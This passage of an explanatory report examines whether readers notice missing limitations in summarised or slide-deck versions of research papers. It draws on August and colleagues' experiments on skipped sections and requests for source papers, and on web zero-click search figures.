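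None of the comprehension experiments above measured whether readers notice that information is missing, and a reader can do well on a quiz about a slide without wondering what it omits. Researchers could measure this directly by asking people what else they would need to know before acting on a deck. An engineer who looked at the flattened leak-detection slide and asked which pipes the researchers had tested would have found the gap without seeing the paper. Comparing specialists with newcomers would also show how much prior knowledge helps.

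Readers may skip the limitations even when a summary includes them. August and colleagues tested summaries with five sections that readers had to click to open. Across three experiments, readers most often skipped the section headed "What are the limitations of the findings?" It accounted for 25% of all skipped sections, compared with the 20% expected if people had skipped sections at random.

People rarely skipped sections, though, averaging 0.113 skipped sections per summary in the first experiment. If a quarter of the skipped sections were limitations, people left the limitations unopened in about 3% of summaries. The participants were paid, and the website prompted them to read for at least 30 seconds, so people at work may skip more. Even so, many readers would probably see a clearly labelled limitations slide, which makes it worse if the tool leaves that slide out.

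In the first experiment, readers who knew the topic well skipped 0.68 more sections of the simplest summaries than of the extracts. Only 26 of the 597 readings in that experiment were by people with that much knowledge, but August and colleagues found the same tendency in both later experiments, one of which had many more knowledgeable readers. The people best able to spot a missing condition may therefore pay less attention to a deck that looks too basic for them.

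### Whether readers go back to the source

Readers can recover missing details if they open the source, but few seem to want to. August and colleagues let readers tick a box to receive the original paper, and readers did so for 14.7% of the summaries in the first experiment. The rate was between 14.0% and 15.5% for all three versions, so simple wording didn't generally put people off the paper. The exception was readers with a little knowledge of the topic, who asked for the paper 18 percentage points less often after the simplest version than after the extracts.

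Asking for a paper is also easier than reading it, so the share who would have checked a particular claim is probably lower than 14.7%. But these people were reading about topics they hadn't chosen, and an engineer who has to justify a purchase has a better reason to check.

Figures from web search are consistent with this but harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports an estimate that up to 68% of Google searches in the United States ended without a click to a public website in the first four months of 2026. Many of those searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, need no further reading, and the figure covers all searches, not just those with an AI summary. It doesn't measure how often people check a summary of a document they care about.

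Unlike someone reading search results, the person who makes a deck usually has the source file already and can look up a vague bullet in a minute or two, especially if the slide gives a page number. Someone who receives the deck by email may not have the paper, and has no reason to ask for it if they think the slides are complete.
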